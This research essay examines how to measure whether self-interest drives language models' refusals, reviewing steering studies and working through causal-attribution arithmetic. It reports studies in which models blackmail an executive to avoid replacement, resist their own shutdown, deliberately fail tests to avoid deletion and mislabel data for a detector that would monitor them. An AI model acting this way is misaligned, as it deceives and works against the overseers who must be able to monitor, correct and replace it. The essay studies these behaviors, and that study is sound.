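*What makes AI desperate enough to blackmail*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, attributes 82.7% of how a language model judges AI self-preservation to a single feature, and only 10.6% to the features that recognize AI. Another version of what appears to be the same experiment gives a figure of 96.3%, described as the result at the best steering strength. It is unclear why the two figures differ. The experiment is weak evidence about self-preservation, because it mainly measured how the model evaluated statements, and suppressing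 the feature made the model's writing worse. A figure from the best of several steering strengths also shows only how far someone can push the model's judgment, not what normally drives it.

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, took the opposite approach and steered as little as possible, trying up to five strengths per scenario and keeping the smallest that made the model accept a shutdown it had preferred to avoid. This changed the decision in only 2 of 96 new shutdown scenarios, each time only when the two answers came in one particular order. Both changes, and two more in an earlier test, occurred when the model itself, rather than another process, was to be shut down. Four cases are too few to show a real difference between the two kinds of shutdown, and Davaripour says the labels describe behavior without implying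 a motive.

### Self-preservation statements and blackmail in Gemma 3

*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* (ICML 2026) studies behavior closer to self-interest. In Gemma-3-27B-it, removing a refusal direction raised the share of responses that affirmed self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Suppressing a separate direction related to the model's assistant identity had a similar effect.

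Here, activity associated with refusal keeps the model from expressing self-interest, which is almost the reverse of the claim that self-interest drives refusals. The 50-point rise doesn't establish that the model had a hidden wish to survive, because a model that is less inclined to decline may agree more readily with whatever a question suggests.

The study also tested the model for blackmail in a scenario where it faces shutdown and replacement. Steering along a direction derived from the model's responses to Zen koans reduced blackmail by 46 points and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.4 points. This direction was distinct from both the refusal direction and the representation linked to self-preservation statements, so the study concludes that the reduction came through another pathway.

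These results suggest that researchers should measure the statements and the blackmail separately. If a single "self-preservation" mediator produced both, one would expect an intervention on it to change both. A direction could account for most of what a model says about its survival but very little of what it does when threatened with replacement. And since at least two directions suppress the statements, the share mediated by either may depend on whether the other is still active.

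*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a similar split in the smaller Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in about two thirds of runs on one prompt. Steering along a direction that tracked the model's decision did not easily change that decision, but steering along a direction contrasting "desperate" with "calm" raised or lowered the blackmail rate.

A model can even represent harm to itself without protecting itself. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a direction in language models that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When steering or fine-tuning strengthened this direction, Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when the button offered them nothing.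 Pain usually has the opposite effect in animals, making them avoid harm. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the result more as a disruption of harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape. Someone who labeled the direction "self-interest" because of what activates it would have predicted the wrong behavior.

### Changing whose fate is at stake

Researchers can avoid some of these labeling problems by changing the prompt. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) asked models whether to replace a deployed AI system with a slightly better candidate. Each model saw the same test scores twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the percentage of scenarios in which the model favored whichever system it was supposed to be. Most of the 23 models exceeded 40%, and rates ranged from 3.5%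 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

This rate is closely related to a total effect. Scenarios in which the model gives the same answer in both roles cancel out, so

self-preservation rate − opposite reversals = P(keep | deployed) − P(keep | candidate)

where "keep" means keeping the deployed system and an opposite reversal means favoring the other system in both roles. The right-hand side is the total effect of the role on the decision. The correction matters because a model that answered at random would have a self-preservation rate of 25% and a total effect of zero. Migliarini and colleagues found opposite reversals to be extremely rare, so their rates should be close to total effects.

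The comparison changes only the model's role, but it doesn't show what inside the model mediates the effect. Models may just argue for whichever side the prompt assigns them. To check this, the researchers asked the same models to judge as outsiders. When cast as candidates, the models tended to agree with their outsider judgments. When cast as the deployed system, the models with the highest rates often disagreed with theirs, so most of the inconsistency came from resisting replacement.

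The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. For one version of Qwen3-30B, it was 76.6% under the standard prompt, 67.9% when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model, and 32.1% when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues caution that their measure does not capture motivations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two earlier studies of self-preservation. It notes that models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organization, and that the evidence cannot yet separate self-preservation from simpler responses to the scenarios' design.

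Nobody appears to have measured what share of models' refusals of harmful requests is caused by self-interest. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models give for refusing. They mostly gave ethical reasons, citing policy in 6% of cases and inability in 1%, but the reason a model gives may not be what caused it to refuse.

The closest study, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested how 15 models acting as agents handle decisions about themselves, such as whether to carry out their own shutdown. In 12 scenarios, agents resisted and blocked the outcome their principal needed in 24% of episodes when the consequence was permanent deletion, and in 12% when it was only a restricted mode. Resistance in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while resistance in which it cited its task stayed at 12%. The stated reasons do seem informative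 here, because the two kinds of resistance responded differently when the agent had less to lose.

Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differ only in who bears the cost of the decision:

| Behavior | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling data for a deception detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor a peer or a human |
| Deliberately failing a knowledge test | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
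| Resisting an instruction to uninstall itself | 10% if only the agent's memory is lost | 54% if a clinic's only copy of its notes is lost too |

The detector and the knowledge test show that agents behave differently because a change affects them. But the clinic's notes show that most resistance to an agent's own removal can come from concern for somebody else, so the rate at which agents resist shutdown doesn't measure how often they act out of self-interest. In another pair, agents resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64% of episodes) than when it would remove the agent (51%).

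These results also depend on the outcome measure. When the scenario changed so that the shutdown or other step would happen unless the agent intervened, the share of episodes with any resistance rose from 30% to 35%, but the share of those episodes in which the agent blocked the outcome fell from 82% to less than half. The benchmark also lowers only one pressure at a time, so, as with Gemma's two sets of features, nobody can calculate from it how the pressures interact.

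## One hundred refusals: what "percent driven by self-interest" could mean

Most of the percentages so far were shares of a difference between two kinds of request. But someone who reads that N percent of a model's refusals are driven by self-interest will probably think that self-interest caused N out of every 100 refusals. This count seems to avoid the problem of interaction, because each refusal is a separate event.

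Suppose a model refused 100 requests. It always gives its most probable reply, so the same request always gets the same answer. A researcher reruns each request three times, once with self-interest removed, once with recognition of harm removed, and once with both removed. Assume for now that the researcher can remove each cause cleanly and has labeled it correctly. With both removed, the model complies with all 100 requests. The refusals fall into four groups, depending on whether the model complies in each of the other two runs.

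| What the refusal needs | Number | Self-interest removed | Recognition of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only self-interest | 20 | Complies | Refuses |
| Only recognition of harm | 30 | Refuses | Complies |
| Both | 40 | Complies | Complies |
| Either one | 10 | Refuses | Refuses |

No other group is possible. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, recount how Greenland and Poole analyzed the 16 ways an individual can respond to two causes. There are 16 because each of the four combinations of causes (both, neither, or only one of the two) either produces the outcome or doesn't. For these requests, two of the combinations are already settled, because the model refuses when both causes are present and complies when neither is. The two combinations with only one cause present allow four patterns.

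### Counts that sum to 130 and 70

Removing self-interest ends 60 refusals, the 20 that need only self-interest and the 40 that need both self-interest and recognition of harm. Removing recognition of harm ends 70, the 30 that need only that recognition and the same 40. The two counts sum to 130 because both include those 40 and neither includes the 10 refusals for which either cause is enough.

The researcher could instead count the refusals that each cause can sustain by itself. Self-interest can sustain 20 + 10 = 30, and recognition of harm can sustain 30 + 10 = 40. These sufficiency counts sum to 70 rather than 100 because they include twice the 10 refusals that either cause can sustain by itself and leave out the 40 that neither can.

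The interaction is 100 − 30 − 40 + 0 = 30. The removal counts add up to 30 more than 100, and the sufficiency counts add up to 30 less than 100.

The Shapley share, which averages over the two orders, is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 for self-interest and 55 for recognition of harm. These shares sum to 100 only because the rule splits some refusals equally between the two causes, although each run produces either a whole refusal or none. Self-interest gets half of each refusal that needs both causes and half of each refusal for which either is enough, so its share is 20 + 40/2 + 10/2 = 45.

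"Driven by self-interest" could also mean that self-interest was the only relevant cause, which is true of 20 refusals, or that it played any part, which is true of 20 + 40 + 10 = 70. So 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 70% are all defensible, even though the researcher knows exactly how the model responds to every request.

### When opposite interactions cancel

In a modified version of the example, 25 refusals need both causes, and either cause alone is enough for another 25. The other two groups stay at 20 and 30.

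| Self-interest's role | Original set | Changed set |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that end when it is removed | 60 | 45 |
| Refusals that it sustains alone | 30 | 45 |
| Shapley share | 45 | 45 |
| Interaction | 30 | 0 |
| Refusals with no individual split | 50 | 50 |

The three figures for self-interest are now all 45, and those for recognition of harm are all 55. Half the refusals still can't be assigned to one cause or divided between the two, but a researcher who saw only these figures might conclude that self-interest caused 45 refusals and recognition of harm caused the other 55.

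The average interaction is zero because the 25 refusals that need both causes contribute +1 each, and the 25 that either cause alone would produce contribute −1 each.

A third set, in which 45 refusals need only self-interest and 55 need only recognition of harm, would produce the same totals. In that set, the 45 does count separate refusals. The totals are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 90 refusals that cannot be individually split between the two causes. In the case with 90, 45 refusals need both causes, either cause is enough for another 45, and the remaining 10 need only recognition of harm.

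The researcher can tell these sets apart only by comparing the two removal runs request by request. In the third set, every refusal ends under exactly one removal. In the changed set, 25 refusals end under both removals and 25 under neither.

A statistical test on the totals would miss this. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) proposes testing whether an interaction differs from zero and using a simpler decomposition if it does not. But it also gives an example in which interactions in different subgroups cancel, so a test on the whole population finds none. Interactions of opposite sign also occur in real networks. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the S-inhibition heads interact with the heads that detect a repeated name, and found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs. The S-inhibition heads' interactions with the two negative name movers were positive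 in all eight pairs, so adding the two sets together would partly cancel them.

An average effect can hide causation in the same way. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl describes a bet on a fair coin. Heads and tails each win half the time, so the choice between them has no average effect on winning, even though it decides whether the person wins each toss. A bookmaker who ignored the bets and paid out at random would produce the same win rates, so even a controlled experiment could not distinguish the two games. With a language model, a researcher can rerun the same request and see what would have happened otherwise.

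The cancellation matters in practice if the two groups come from different kinds of request. Suppose the 25 refusals that need both causes come from requests to retrain the model, and the 25 for which either cause is enough come from requests to delete it. Removing self-interest would end all 25 refusals of retraining and none of the refusals of deletion, so the overall figure of 45 would be a poor forecast for users who mostly make one kind of request.

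The Shapley share is especially uninformative here. It stays at 45 as long as the two groups without an individual split contain 50 refusals in total, even though removing self-interest could end anywhere from 20 to 70 refusals.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The removal and sufficiency counts resemble two quantities that Pearl defined in 1999. Let X = 1 if self-interest is active and Y = 1 if the model refuses. Y₁ is what the model would do with self-interest active, and Y₀ is what it would do without it.

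- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PN is the share of refusals with self-interest active that would not have happened without it. If self-interest was active in all 100 refusals, PN is 60%, the same as the removal count. But self-interest may have been inactive in some of the 30 refusals that need only recognition of harm. If it was inactive in 20 of them, PN is 60 / 80 = 75%.

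PS differs more from the sufficiency count. PS is the share of requests answered while self-interest was inactive that the model would refuse if self-interest became active. The sufficiency count of 30 comes from requests that the model refused, with recognition of harm removed. The count equals PS only in an altered model that cannot recognize harm, and only for these 100 requests. The experiment that activated self-reference features in Gemma 2 came closer to measuring PS because it used benign prompts.

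Pearl illustrates the difference with a firing squad of two perfect marksmen who shoot only on their captain's signal. If both shoot, the prisoner would have died without either one's shot. Neither shot was necessary, so PN is 0 for each. If no signal comes and the prisoner lives, a shot from either marksman would have been enough to kill him, so PS is 1 for each. The 10 refusals for which either cause is enough have the same structure.

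Neither quantity fully captures what people mean by "driven by". Pearl points out that if we relied only on necessity, we would explain a fire by citing the oxygen in the room. Similarly, all 100 refusals depend on the model's ability to read the request, so that ability would score 100%. If we relied only on sufficiency, we could miss what happened in a particular case. For example, a shot from 1,000 meters rarely kills anyone, but it explains the death of someone it hit.

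The count also becomes less definite if the model samples its replies at random. Pearl shows that PN has no unique value when a causal model specifies only the probability of each outcome. In the first refusal model, the harmful request led to refusal 95% of the time with the self-representation intact and 45% of the time with it patched down. In 100 pairs of runs, each with one intact run and one patched run, that gives 95 intact refusals and 45 patched refusals. If all 45 patched refusals are paired with intact refusals, then 50 of the 95 intact refusals depended on the self-representation, or 53%. But 5 of the 45 could instead be paired with the 5 intact runs in which the model complied, and then 55 of the 95 depended on it, or 58%.

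Tian and Pearl's later article with the same main title, *Probabilities of causation* (2000), derives these limits in general form. If removing the cause can never create a refusal, the lower limit is the exact answer. Researchers could also use the same random numbers in both runs, but different ways of doing this can pair the replies differently.

### Matching figures to questions

| Question | Original set | Changed set | How to answer it |
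|---|---|---|---|
| How many refusals would survive without self-interest? | 40 | 55 | Remove self-interest and rerun |
| How many would self-interest produce alone? | 30 | 45 | Remove recognition of harm and rerun |
| How many need both causes? | 40 | 25 | Compare the two runs for each request |
| For how many is either cause enough? | 10 | 25 | Compare the two runs for each request |
| How much credit should self-interest get? | 45 | 45 | Choose a rule, here Shapley's |

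Every question in the table except the last has a factual answer once the researcher has fixed the intervention and the prompts. An experiment can settle whether 40 refusals would remain, but people who disagree about whether self-interest should get 45% of the credit can only argue about which rule for dividing credit suits their purpose.

The factual answers still depend on the intervention. Zero ablation and mean ablation may give different answers, and retraining the model to be indifferent to its own fate could give a third, since the model might learn to refuse the same requests for other reasons.

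Starting from refusals also leaves out requests that the model answered because of self-interest. Pearce and Greenland quote a definition of antagonism in which one factor can block the other's effect. Self-interest might block a refusal in this way when an agent complies with a harmful request to avoid being replaced. If removing self-interest ended 60 of the 100 refusals but created 15 new ones, the number of refusals would fall to 55, not 40. To predict the overall refusal rate, a developer therefore has to include requests that the model originally answered.

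### When a single figure is enough

Suppose the developer asks only how many of these refusals would end if a particular set of features were removed. The answer is 60. The removal counts for the two causes sum to 130, but this isn't a problem because the developer is not dividing the refusals between the causes.

Courts often ask the same kind of question. As Pearl explains, a plaintiff must show, usually to the standard of "more probable than not", that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. If two defendants' actions were both necessary for the injury, the plaintiff can meet this test against both defendants. A court might later have to divide the damages between them, which is a separate question and requires a rule.

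A single figure is also reasonable if interaction is small compared with the total effect. The mediator's shares in the two orders differ by exactly

|INT| / |total effect|

so an interaction of 2 refusals out of 100 changes the share by only 2 percentage points. Suppose 44 refusals need only self-interest, 52 need only recognition of harm, 3 need both, and either cause is enough for 1. Removing self-interest ends 47 refusals, self-interest alone sustains 45, and the Shapley share is 46. Saying that self-interest accounts for "about 46%" of these refusals would mislead almost nobody, because 96 of them have a single cause.

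In the changed set, the average interaction was zero, so the formula gives no difference between the orders, but 50 refusals could not be individually split between the two causes. A claim about individual refusals, unlike one about the average refusal rate, therefore requires not only a small average interaction but also that few refusals need both causes and few could be produced by either cause alone.

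### What to report

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. Its size and sign can warn researchers that a component's measured importance depends on the prompts or on other components. For the original 100 refusals, a researcher could report this:

With greedy decoding, the model refused all 100 requests in the test set, which asked for help modifying AI systems. Setting the self-interest features to their average on benign requests left 40 refusals. Doing the same to the harm features left 30, and doing it to both left none. Self-interest therefore accounts for 60% of the refusals if its features are changed first, or 30% if the harm features are changed first. Forty refusals needed both causes, and either cause alone was enough for 10, so the interaction is positive, at 40 − 10 = 30 refusals.

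This gives the four cells, the range across orders and the sign of the interaction. It also identifies the prompts, the intervention and the scale, which here is a plain count. A reader who prefers the Shapley share can calculate it from these figures, but could not recover them from the 45% alone. If the 100 requests represent a larger set, the researcher should also report the sampling uncertainty. For the 60 refusals that stop when self-interest is removed, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 69%.

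The joint removal is easy to forget, and the study of Gemma 2's self-reference features left it out. The scale also matters, as it did for Gemma 3's abstentions. These counts use the additive scale, which *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* describes as generally preferable for questions about mechanisms.

The description of the prompts should include how the cause came to be active. In an invented lawsuit from Pearl, an experiment finds death rates of 1.6% among patients who receive a drug and 1.4% among those who do not. From these rates, the drug appears to cause only one eighth of the deaths among its users. But when 2,000 patients choose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 nonusers die. At the experiment's 1.4% rate, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The nonusers already account for all 28, so if the drug never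 prevents a death, it must have caused both deaths among the users.

In the same way, activating self-interest on randomly chosen requests might rarely cause a refusal, even if suppressing it would prevent every refusal in which it arises naturally. A researcher who reports only the activation experiment could conclude that self-interest hardly matters, while one who reports only the suppression experiment could conclude that it drives 100% of those refusals.
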